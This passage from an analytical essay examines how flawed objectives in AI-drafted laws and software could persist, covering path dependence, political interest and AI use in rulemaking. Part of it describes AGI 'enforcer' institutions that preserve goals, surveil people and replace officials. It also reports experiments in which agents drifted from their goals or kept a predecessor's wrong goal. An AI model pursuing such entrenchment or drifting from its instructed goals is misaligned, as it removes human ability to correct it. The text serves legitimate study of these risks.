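Together these could produce what he calls a social singularity, the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A widely believed forecast that humanity will lose control of AI might then help prevent that loss of control.

The charge is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that AI would weaken the controls people might use to resist. Jedlička acknowledges that they discuss governance and expect AI-assisted security forces to hold off a revolution. He and they disagree about whether resistance would succeed, and his historical evidence doesn't settle that. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also writes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and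 delay change for decades, or fix a society's path permanently. His evidence makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less plausible, but it doesn't show how often resistance would lead to correction.

His argument against the narrower claim about laws, code and standards is strongest where the harm is visible. People notice a demand for money they don't owe. They complain, newspapers report it, and lawyers take the case. But they also have to blame the right thing. Jedlička remarks that when companies lay people off, the true cause matters less than whom the public blames. If claimants blame a callous office manager, the minister could dismiss him, cancel the debts and leave the audit standard unchanged. Within a few years, the new manager would face the same targets. A fault that never produces an alarming letter, such as a data format with no field for unclaimed supplements, might provoke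 no reaction.

Some of the mechanisms he lists would protect the fault. He predicts that workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it, and at the agency, the contractors and towns would have similar reasons to organize. He also lists path dependence and lock-in, and one of his examples is the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them displace the others. A society can therefore replace arrangements that a great deal of equipment depends on, but in this case it took a major political shock, and the resulting single standard was harder to escape.

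Differences between countries are a better reason for optimism. If one state's agency rewards recoveries and its neighbor's rewards correct payments, auditors can compare the results and copy the rules that work. A flawed benefits law in one country would then fall far short of a permanent global catastrophe. This protection weakens when countries share technical standards or draft their laws with the same few models. Jedlička calls early choices that leave lasting traces in later AI systems "foundational imprints," and he expects the training choices behind them to differ between America, Europe and China. A ministry that uses an imported model would get its imprint too.

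### The conditions these arguments deny

The case for loyal advisers is mainly an argument against the third condition, that people miss the fault or do not act on it early. If the drafting system is itself well aligned, the case also counts against the second, since the arrangement would serve what people want. The argument from slow adoption also counts against the third condition, because people would have time to find faults before many other things came to depend on them. Jedlička's argument counts against the third and, where public anger can force a repeal even after many years, the fifth. The critics all accept that AI will shape important arrangements, and none gives a strong reason why other institutions won't come to depend on those arrangements. If everyone knows about a fault but some people profit from it, the people it harms would therefore have to remove it against the opposition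 of those who rely on it.

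## The case that lasting lock-in needs an enforcer

The third view of the danger is that an arrangement lasts for centuries only if something actively defends it, by spotting threats, stopping them and repairing the damage. On this view, the difficulty of reversing an arrangement delays change by only years or decades. Even if the banks, contractors and towns defeated every attempt to reform the benefits agency's rule for forty years, the rule would not survive the next four hundred without such a defender.

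The reasoning is partly arithmetic. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 percent chance that somebody removes the rule. The chances that it survives for forty years and for four hundred are

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

A lock-in has an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if its risk of ending averages about 0.07 percent a year, through every war, financial crisis and change of government. An enforcer is meant to keep the risk that low, but the risk may also fall without one. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, a post on policies decided by referendum, reports that the risk for these policies is much lower after the first few decades.

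The contractors have reason to defend the agency's scheme, much like the pro-AI bloc that Jedlička predicts. But they want to protect their income and would accept a different rule that paid them just as much, so a government could buy them out. An enforcer whose goal was the rule itself would refuse the money.

### How an enforcer could work

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe such an enforcer in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

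The institution first has to preserve its goal exactly. A written text preserves it only in part, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a technology they never saw. An AI system could instead learn the goal by discussing a huge range of difficult cases with the founders, and the institution could store the whole system. Keeping several copies protects it against random damage. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about 0.03 percent of the time, and among five about 0.001 percent. Keeping the copies in different places protects against fires and earthquakes, which can destroy everything in one building.

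The institution then has to carry out the goal competently. Human officials have desires of their own, so it would hand every essential task to AI systems that share its goal. Finnveden and colleagues think aligning these systems is easier than the general problem of aligning AI, because they need only human-level ability and don't have to compete with unaligned systems, which a dominant institution could ban. But systems that act in the world have to learn, and learning could shift their goals. To guard against this, the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system whenever a hard decision came up. It could also give several such copies the evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts. If the risk of drift seemed great enough, it could even forbid philosophy or halt technological progress.

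Finally, an enforcer has to prevent disruption. The three authors assume an institution with no military or economic rival, whose AI systems could watch for anyone building dangerous weapons or a competing power. In 2022, renting the computing power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 an hour, so constant human-level surveillance would have cost about $88,000 a year per person watched. The authors expect that price to fall steeply and doubt that an enforcer would need to watch everyone.

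They consider the arguments about preservation and disruption solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. Experiments with present-day AI agents give some reason for that caution. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, found that every agent tested tended to stray further from its goal on long tasks that required it to adapt under pressure. Newer agents did much better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all kept to their goal through thirty rounds of managing a simulated stock portfolio, despite messages urging them to abandon it. But these agents were following instructions for a short time, while an enforcer would have to keep its goal for centuries.

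### What would still act on the agency

States have rarely been stable for long. Finnveden and colleagues list four sources of instability and argue that AGI could remove each of them.

| Source of instability | Example | What an enforcer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | Govern the whole world, leaving no outsiders |
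| Aging and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | Rely on AI systems that do not age, or end human aging |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Become so dominant that no invention lets a rival overtake it |
| Internal revolt | Soldiers launch a coup or stand aside for one | Replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems |

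Nobody at the agency would do any of the things in the last column to protect the rule, so whether it survived would depend on how much each source of instability threatens a bureaucracy.

Aging and death barely threaten the rule, because it runs in software and doesn't depend on any leader staying alive. It even becomes slightly more secure as the officials who remember that the agency was supposed to pay people correctly die. Even without an enforcer, the rule has some of the preservation one would provide, because code can be copied unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes the long life of some religions and political institutions partly to people's ability to copy scriptures and constitutions in the same way.

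A foreign invader could still abolish the agency, though he might keep software that brings in money. A neighboring country can also undermine an arrangement by example. The three authors cite Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A neighbor whose agency paid claims correctly might embarrass the minister in the same way.

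Revolt is harder to judge. A newly elected government could repeal the rule, so claimants would not have to defeat an army. But a revolutionary government might leave the agency alone for years, because it would need the monthly housing payments to continue.

Technological and social change is the most serious threat to lock-in. The agency will need new software when computers change, and new rules when people live, work or earn in ways that don't fit the old categories. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson writes that software is immortal and yet "consistently rots." Each time people replace it, somebody has to decide what the new system should do. An enforcer would make sure the new system kept the old objective. Without one, the objective survives only if the people or AI systems doing the work copy it, deliberately or not.

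Suppose that the agency rebuilds its system every 25 years, and that each rebuild has an 80 percent chance of copying the recovery objective. After 500 years, or 20 rebuilds, the chance that the objective is still there is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

If AI did the rebuilding and copied the objective 99 percent of the time, the chance would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Five centuries without a defender are therefore plausible only if AI systems reliably copy objectives that nobody told them to keep.

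In the portfolio experiment, Menon and colleagues had newer agents take over from a weaker one that had already strayed from its goal. Many continued in the same direction, even though their instructions stated the right goal. In one version, most of the agents recognized the right goal and put new money toward it, but failed to sell the shares their predecessor had bought for the wrong one. An AI system that inherited the agency's case files might likewise treat new claims correctly but leave the old definitions in place. The results varied a lot between models, however, and GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The newer agents also ran for only ten rounds after taking over. The experiment shows that a fault can pass from one system to the next without a defender, but not how many times in a row that would happen.

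### Persistence without a defender

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an enforcer would be enough for lasting lock-in, not that one is necessary. They add that values might settle with little dedicated effort once society had made every major invention, people no longer died of old age, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well. Most of what now disturbs a bureaucracy would then be gone, so the agency's rule might last without a defender. But those conditions are demanding, and none of them holds while the rule survives only because nobody has repealed it yet.

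People's values can also outlast what produced them. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, cites historical research tracing differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. According to the paper, reforms that change the rules without changing people's expectations tend to slip back. The agency could therefore drop the recovery standard and still have caseworkers who treat every claimant as a suspected debtor. But a lingering attitude is much vaguer than a rule that pays offices for recoveries, and it could affect claimants quite differently.

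Language models might make such attitudes last longer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from people whose beliefs they have reinforced, until a population converges on false beliefs. The paper offers a mathematical model and evidence that the loop reinforces users' beliefs, but it leaves open how the loop interacts with forces that push people to explore new ideas. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that beliefs that freeze at well-connected points in a network have a disproportionate effect on everyone else. A national audit office that advised many agencies could be such a point. Neither model predicts how long the effect would last in a real society. They therefore weaken the claim that only an enforcer can preserve an objective, but they don't show that anything else can do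 so for centuries.

### Automated constitutions, and two doubts

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a single dominant power could use AGI to keep a constitution in force. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. It would then give that AGI authority over the country, or build every police and military AI to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. A single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify the other's AI systems.

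Such an enforcer would not have to be brutal. MacAskill argues that if a regime could design the preferences of the beings it created, most of its population might sincerely support it, and it would not need to spy on them.

Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. He writes in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and that technology seems less likely to remove that threat than to remove aging or disorder. One power might gain a decisive lead, or the great powers might agree on borders they could enforce, but he is "far from confident" about any of it.

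Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. He also distinguishes two routes to stable values that he thinks MacAskill mixes up. In one, a power takes over the world and imposes its values. In the other, decentralized competition eventually makes the fittest values the most common without an enforcer.

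Competition could therefore preserve a flawed objective that helped its owners win. The agency's objective is unlikely to survive this way, because false debts move money from claimants to the state and its contractors without producing anything. A country that collected them would gain little over a rival that paid its claims correctly. A faulty objective in a weapons program or a profitable industry might help its owners more, as it helps the firms in Critch's story of the production web.

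### Lock-in escape velocity

A small chance of lasting for centuries unaided would matter less if new means of entrenchment became available in the meantime. MacAskill describes how a short entrenchment could become a long one. The leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years. In that time they develop the means to secure it for another twenty, and in those twenty, for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity," by analogy with the speed needed to escape a planet's gravity.

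Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to 10,230 years. The leaders last that long only if every extension succeeds. If each period carried a 10 percent risk of losing power, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each time, the chance would be about 81 percent. The leaders therefore have to lower their risk of losing power in each period as well as plan further ahead.

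The benefits rule has no leaders to do this. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, observed that the example seems to hold the rulers' motives constant while their power grows. Nobody at the agency has a motive to extend the recovery objective for its own sake, so nothing ensures that its second decade in force leads to a third. But in the same post, MacAskill writes that bad lock-in could develop gradually "without anyone initially having some grand long-term plan." A group might begin by securing only its own position and later start to lock in particular laws. If it locked in the laws already in force, it could accidentally include a flawed one.

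That possibility connects this view to the argument for permanent catastrophe, because a flawed rule would only have to survive on its own until somebody automated enforcement, rather than for centuries. If that happened in twenty years, a rule with a 2 percent yearly risk of removal would have a 67 percent chance of surviving until then, compared with 0.03 percent over four centuries. MacAskill thinks AGI is likely within years or decades, and that the point of no return could come well before the technology for indefinite lock-in exists. On that timetable, evidence that bad rules last for decades would matter even to someone who worries only about the very long term.

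He suggests that this could happen with the values of the American founders. They wrote liberal principles into a constitution, which helped those principles survive in modified form for over 250 years. If the United States then won the race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on those principles, the founders would have shaped the very distant future through technology they never imagined. But generations of judges and citizens have defended the Constitution because they admire it. An obscure audit standard would have to survive until institutions were automated without anyone admiring it, and the people who decided what to automate would have to leave it in.

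Automated enforcement could still leave the rule open to repeal. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. If the state built its AI that way, parliament could repeal the recovery standard and the AI would carry out the repeal. If the state instead told the AI to protect existing law from amendment, the AI would defend the standard even though nobody had specifically chosen to protect it. The danger would then come from whoever decided which laws the AI should protect, and against whom.

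## The case that the problem is already here and is political

Deciding which laws an AI should protect is a political choice. Some scholars of law, economics and technology argue that people have long made such choices when they design software and machines, usually without putting them to a vote. This fourth view holds that objectives open to dispute already govern much of daily life, that identifiable people chose them, and that they last because somebody benefits. If the benefits agency rewarded recoveries for forty years, these scholars would look first at the contractors who took a share of the money recovered.

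### Machines and code that take sides

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that technologies can embody political choices. His best-known example is Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York for decades. In Winner's account, Moses made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because buses could not legally use the parkways anyway.

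Winner also describes Cyrus McCormick's harvesting machine factory in Chicago, which in the 1880s installed expensive new casting machines that unskilled men could operate. The castings were worse and cost more than before, but McCormick no longer needed the skilled workers who had organized a union. After three years the union was gone, and the company abandoned the machines.

A design can favor one side without anyone plotting it. Winner's example is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner blamed a long-standing pattern in which research, invention and the profits of large growers reinforced one another, rather than a conspiracy.

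The law professor Lawrence Lessig applied similar reasoning to software in 2000, in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. He argues that code regulates people much as law does, because it determines what they can do online and who can watch them. A website for adults could accept a certificate that proves only that a visitor is over 18, or demand one that also reveals her name, address and citizenship. Programmers build whichever their incentives favor, and if neither customers nor the law rewards privacy, the code won't protect it. Lessig writes that "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place," because programmers still make the choice.

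### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) shows how software can change a law without a vote. Programmers have to translate legal rules into a much more limited language, but few of them know the law well, and they may prefer yes-or-no questions. For example, American food stamps, which help poor people buy food, were limited to three months for unemployed adults without children. The rule had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions, and a programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. That would create a new policy without the usual public comment.

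Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determined who qualified for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets exceeded limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. The *Denver Post* reported the problem in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

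Several checks had failed by then. The state tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide, and the contractor that built it had not assessed whether it might break the law. Caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions before they became final, but as Citron explains, people tend to trust such systems even when they suspect a malfunction. Caseworkers who did spot errors entered fictitious data to get around them. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for these workarounds.

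The case is good evidence that software can override the law for years under human supervision, but weaker evidence that anyone wanted it to. Some of the wrong rules gave people too much, such as one that granted food stamps to students who didn't qualify, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million back from Colorado. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a follow-up to Citron's article, attributes wrong rules in benefits systems more often to mistakes or inattention. It also finds that underfunded agencies automated largely to contain costs. Cost-cutting may explain why Colorado tested so little, but nobody seems to have profited from the cancer rule.

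### Whose objective the system serves

Several works have made this case since 2025. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) defines AI as building systems that maximize a measurable objective. He argues that such systems are typically controversial because people disagree about the objective, not because the AI failed to achieve it. One of his examples is software that screens out job applicants who might join a union. More accurate software would serve the employer better and harm more applicants.

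If he is right, making AI follow instructions better won't fix the problem whenever the instructions serve the wrong interest. Suppose the ministry in the agency example cares more about saving money than about paying people correctly. A perfectly obedient language model would write an audit standard that saved more money, and the widow would still go without her supplement. David Autor (2026), an economist who reviewed Kasy's book on the subject, accepts this argument. His example is Facebook's algorithms, which maximize engagement and profit exactly as their designers intended.

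Kasy, in *The Means of Prediction*, the book that Autor reviewed, argues that control over AI's objectives belongs to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build it. His later research brief explains why so few people do. It cites a formula for the prediction error of language models that researchers at Google DeepMind estimated in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

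Here $L$ is the error, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. $E$ is the error that remains however large the model is, because language is partly unpredictable. Halving the second term requires a model about 7.7 times as large, and halving the third requires about 12 times as much text. Only very rich companies can keep paying for such improvements, and Kasy says their spending has driven out non-commercial competitors.

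This is a better explanation of who controls the largest models than of who controls a benefits rule. The agency's staff did not need a data center to get the standard they wanted. The model's owner influences the draft through training, but a ministry can reject it.

Kasy's remedy is to give the people whom a system affects a say in its objective. Autor highlights the book's idea of a temporary panel of randomly chosen citizens, much like a jury. Such a panel could decide whether the agency should score underpayments as well as overpayments, and its members wouldn't have to understand the software. As Autor puts it, people don't need to be automotive engineers to vote on who has the right of way at a crosswalk. But a panel works only if its members know what the objective is. Nobody could have debated Colorado's cancer rule before it took effect, because it existed only in the code.

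Hartzog and Silbey's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) puts less weight on who owns AI and argues that AI's design is incompatible with institutions such as the rule of law and a free press, which depend on transparency and accountability. According to Stanford CIS's summary, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they attribute most of the damage to AI that works as intended. Winner had similarly argued that people could have designed some technologies differently, but that a few, such as the atomic bomb, require a particular kind of authority. If current AI is in the second group, changing who chooses its objectives won't be enough.

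Autor also asks whether Kasy's argument is really about AI or about corporate power in general, and says the book doesn't fully answer this. The same question came up in the comments on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025). David Manheim thought critics of gradual disempowerment could reasonably say that companies already ignore laws and power is already concentrated, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. David Krueger disagreed about the reasons, at least if one counts older technologies that process information and help turn money into influence. He saw gradual disempowerment more as a continuation of historical trends, whereas Duvenaud stresses what changes once people become redundant.

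### When nobody can remove it and when somebody wants to keep it

The main dispute with the other views is about why a flawed objective lasts. *Persistence through complexity* means that people want to remove it but find the reversal cost too high. *Persistence through interest* means that they could afford to remove it, but someone with influence prefers to keep it. Both can be true of one arrangement, as a simple condition shows. The ministry removes a rule if

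$$V > R + B$$

where $V$ is the value of removing it to those who decide, $R$ is the reversal cost, and $B$ is the weight they give to what the beneficiaries would lose. Let $V$ be $10 million. If $R$ is $4 million and $B$ is $9 million, the rule stays, but it would go if the beneficiaries lost their stake. If $R$ is $12 million, it would stay even then. If $R$ and $B$ are $6 million each, the rule stays, and eliminating either one would be enough to end it.

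The most informative evidence would be how quickly the standard changes after its beneficiaries' incentives do. Parliament could forbid contractors to take a share of recoveries and replace the towns' lost revenue with a grant, while leaving the software, the precedents and the banks' certificates alone. If the ministry then dropped the standard within a year, the beneficiaries' financial interest had been keeping it in place. The cause would be complexity if the standard remained ten years later even though everyone wanted it gone.

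McCormick's machines fit the first pattern because the company got rid of them once they had done their work. RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched users' hard disks and reported back to its maker, fits it too. Lessig recounts that its maker defended the practice when people discovered it but soon promised to stop. Neither case is much evidence about systems that many other institutions depend on.

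In 2023, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned that software in several states was deciding renewals for whole families, although federal rules required a separate decision for each person (CMS 2023). Children often qualify at higher family incomes than their parents do, so a child could lose coverage because a parent no longer qualified. Three weeks later, the agency announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage (*Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*, CMS 2023). A preliminary assessment had found the fault in thirty states, according to America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association, and a CMS official expected that repairing the software might take several months.

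The states could therefore agree to undo much of the harm within weeks, while the code needed months to fix. Complexity delayed the correction but did not lock the error in. The test is imperfect, however, because some states may have learned of the fault from the same warning that put pressure on them. It also doesn't show that any state knowingly kept the error because it saved money.

Companies can profit from complexity, which makes the two causes harder to separate. Fortune (2024) reported that twenty-five states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run their benefits systems, under contracts worth at least $6 billion. The same investigation found that errors in these systems can take years to fix. KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* gives the example of Michigan, whose system wrongly gave disabled people more limited coverage or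 none. In Georgia, Deloitte estimated that 35 changes to the state's system would take more than 104,000 hours, or about 3,000 hours per change, according to documents that KFF Health News obtained. The work may be that hard, but the estimate came from the company that maintains the system. The federal government also pays 90 percent of the cost of building such systems and 75 percent of the cost of running them, so a state gains little by insisting on one that is cheaper to change.

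Influential people can also oppose the safeguards that would expose a fault. Colorado later passed a law that gave people the right to notice, an explanation and human review when software made certain decisions about them. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, says the state gutted the law within weeks of the Justice Department joining a lawsuit against it, and blames the threat of losing federal money. If that account is right, the obstacle was political, since the state had already agreed on the rule.

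### Objectives that nobody chose

Defenders of the other views can reply that AI may introduce objectives that nobody chose. At the benefits agency, the language model turned an accidental feature of the ledger into a standard, and the contractors benefited only later. Putting different people in power would not have prevented the error if they had used the same ledger and approved the same draft.

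Somebody still chose to accept the result, which is a good reason to hold officials responsible but doesn't show that they wanted the objective they got. The agency's lawyers, engineers and auditors approved the drafts, just as Colorado's officials chose to launch their system after twenty days of trials. Lessig would argue that people decide what code does even when the public plays no part. Someone who approves a draft she can't evaluate has chosen to take a risk, but better motives alone wouldn't help her see the flaw.

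Once she learns of the fault, keeping it is a choice, as it was for officials who defended Britain's Horizon accounting software and Australia's Robodebt scheme after people had warned them of serious errors. The political view therefore explains why people leave known faults in place better than it explains how those faults arise. It also gives some reason to doubt that one faulty rule would last for centuries only because someone profits from it, since beneficiaries die, go out of business or find something more profitable.

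## Language models in the drafting of laws and official policy

Language models now help to draft laws and regulations in several countries, and they could introduce flawed objectives long before anyone profits from them. The seriousness of this risk depends on how much of the models' text survives review, and on where the objective comes from when nobody has told the model what to aim for.

### From a water meter ordinance to a national program

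*AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the first enacted law known to have been written by AI. In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a council member in Porto Alegre, Brazil, got help from ChatGPT with both the ideas and the wording of an ordinance on replacing water meters. The council passed it unanimously. Rosário had not disclosed before the vote that AI wrote it, so his colleagues had no reason to read it differently from any other bill. Nothing in the essay suggests that the ordinance served a purpose other than his.

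Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative code in 2020. Jon Husted, who was then lieutenant governor, claims that the project eliminated 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Politicians, not the AI, decided to shrink the code. But a state that judged such a project by the number of words removed would be pursuing a proxy objective, because word counts are easier to measure than the usefulness of rules.

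Legislatures are adopting such tools more widely for research, translation and drafting. The French government has trained its own model for legislative tasks. In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organization of national parliaments, published AI guidelines that call for human oversight.

The most ambitious program is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the new office will build an AI system that connects all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system is supposed to track the effects of laws daily and regularly suggest changes. The government claimed that the system would speed up lawmaking, from research and drafting to evaluation and enactment, by up to 70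 percent, but gave no baseline.

Suppose that research and drafting take up 40 percent of the time needed to make a law. Even if AI did both instantly, the process would be only 40 percent shorter. To make it 70 percent shorter, the government would also have to halve the time for evaluation and enactment, when people are most likely to notice a flawed objective. Schneier on Security similarly argues that drafting rarely holds up a law, and that people take longest to amend it, bargain over it and agree.

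Officials have since stressed that people will stay in charge. Human legislators will approve and issue the regulations, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), though the government also expects the legislative cycle to shrink from months to weeks. In January 2026 the government launched a white paper that the cabinet's secretariat had prepared with the technology company Presight and the consulting firm PwC. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a planned "digital twin," a live digital copy of the country's regulatory system that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. Humans would make the decision at every critical point.

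According to *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, one of the white paper's principles prioritises clear, coherent legislation over speed. Other principles cover human oversight, transparency and ethical use. AI would draft new legislation within parameters set by people, and the system would then monitor each new law against defined metrics.

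The choice of metrics could matter more than the drafting. If the UAE's system measured a benefits law by the money recovered, it might keep proposing amendments that raised recoveries, and a human could approve every one of them. In a speech reported in November in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said that governments should judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life. That measure is closer to what people want but much harder to apply. She also said that the system was still in development, that she hoped to open it to legislators and government bodies the following year, and that the 70 percent was still a target. None of these accounts names a law that the system has drafted.

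In April 2026 the UAE's cabinet also set a goal of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. Al Hammadi gave the example of an agent that processes and issues trade licenses. She said the applicant must be treated fairly, know who is responsible and be able to contest a wrong or biased decision. Those safeguards would do more for an applicant refused because the agent misapplied the rules than for one correctly refused under a bad rule.

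### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was planning to use Google's Gemini model to write regulations, citing department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 department staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. When he typed in a topic suggested by an audience member, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing.

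The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, and thought getting a first draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He told colleagues the department didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones, saying "We want good enough," according to the meeting notes.

The department's own staff would be the first to check these drafts, and one employee who saw the demonstration understood the job as proofreading. The department has lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Later checks don't depend on the department. Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency must generally publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule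 in detail. Courts can then set the rule aside if it is arbitrary.

ProPublica found one example of actual use, a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, and relied for it on a single employee who had been briefed on the matter. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" for AI in rulemaking, but two senior technology officials in the administration were skeptical, and one thought it was mostly marketing. The case is therefore good evidence of what the department's leaders intended, but it does little to show that AI has shaped any transportation rule now in force.

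If the plan did go ahead, review could become the weak point. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly evaluate. If a model writes a draft in 20 minutes and a lawyer needs a week to check it, one hour of drafting creates three weeks of checking. He also thinks agencies shouldn't use a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check a model's answer on whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking its answer for all of them is much harder. Even reviewers with enough time may defer to the model's output.

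Other agencies use AI at a different stage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, uses a generative AI tool to analyze public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Such a tool could influence a rule without drafting any of it. If the benefits agency had asked the public about its audit standard, and a model had filed every complaint about unclaimed supplements under "other," the officials might never have learned that the standard ignored underpayments. Ascher suggests testing these tools on past rulemakings, where an agency can compare the model's summary with its own earlier analysis.

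### How much official text comes from models

Officials don't always disclose that they used a model, so researchers have tried to estimate machine assistance from the text itself. Weixin Liang and colleagues did this in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). Models use some words more often than people do, so a collection of documents can be treated as a mixture of the two:

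$$P(w) = (1-\alpha)\,P_H(w) + \alpha\,P_M(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is how often the word $w$ appears in the collection, $P_H(w)$ and $P_M(w)$ are how often it appears in human and machine text, and $\alpha$ is the machine-assisted share. If a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 5 percent of machine sentences and 1.4 percent of a ministry's sentences, then $\alpha$ is 0.4 divided by 4, or 10 percent. In practice, the method combines evidence from many words.

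Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had helped write about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. Their method was off by only a few percentage points when they tested it on text with a known share of machine writing. But it can miss machine text that people have edited heavily, and it may count human text as machine text once people start using words typical of models.

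Evidence from press releases may not apply to laws, and a text's vocabulary says little about its purpose. A model could polish every sentence of a benefits law without changing what the law does, or it could change what the whole agency works toward by writing a single clause, such as the definition of a successful audit.

### Errors, biases and objectives

False statements are only one way a draft law can go wrong, and the easiest to check, but public discussion of AI in lawmaking is often about them.

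| Kind of fault | Example at the benefits agency | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The rules cite a judgment that does not exist | Look up the judgment |
| Bias | The rules treat irregular earnings as a sign of fraud, because much of the training text does | Compare how the rules treat similar claimants |
| Flawed objective | The audit standard rewards recoveries and ignores underpayments | Work out what an office would do to raise its score |

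A dispute over American health grants involved both faulty citations and a disagreement about objectives. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced new rules for teen pregnancy prevention grants that required programs to focus on abstinence. In August a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, temporarily blocked the rules. Of seven articles the department had cited, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes Cooper calling such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." But he did not find that the department had used AI, according to 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*.

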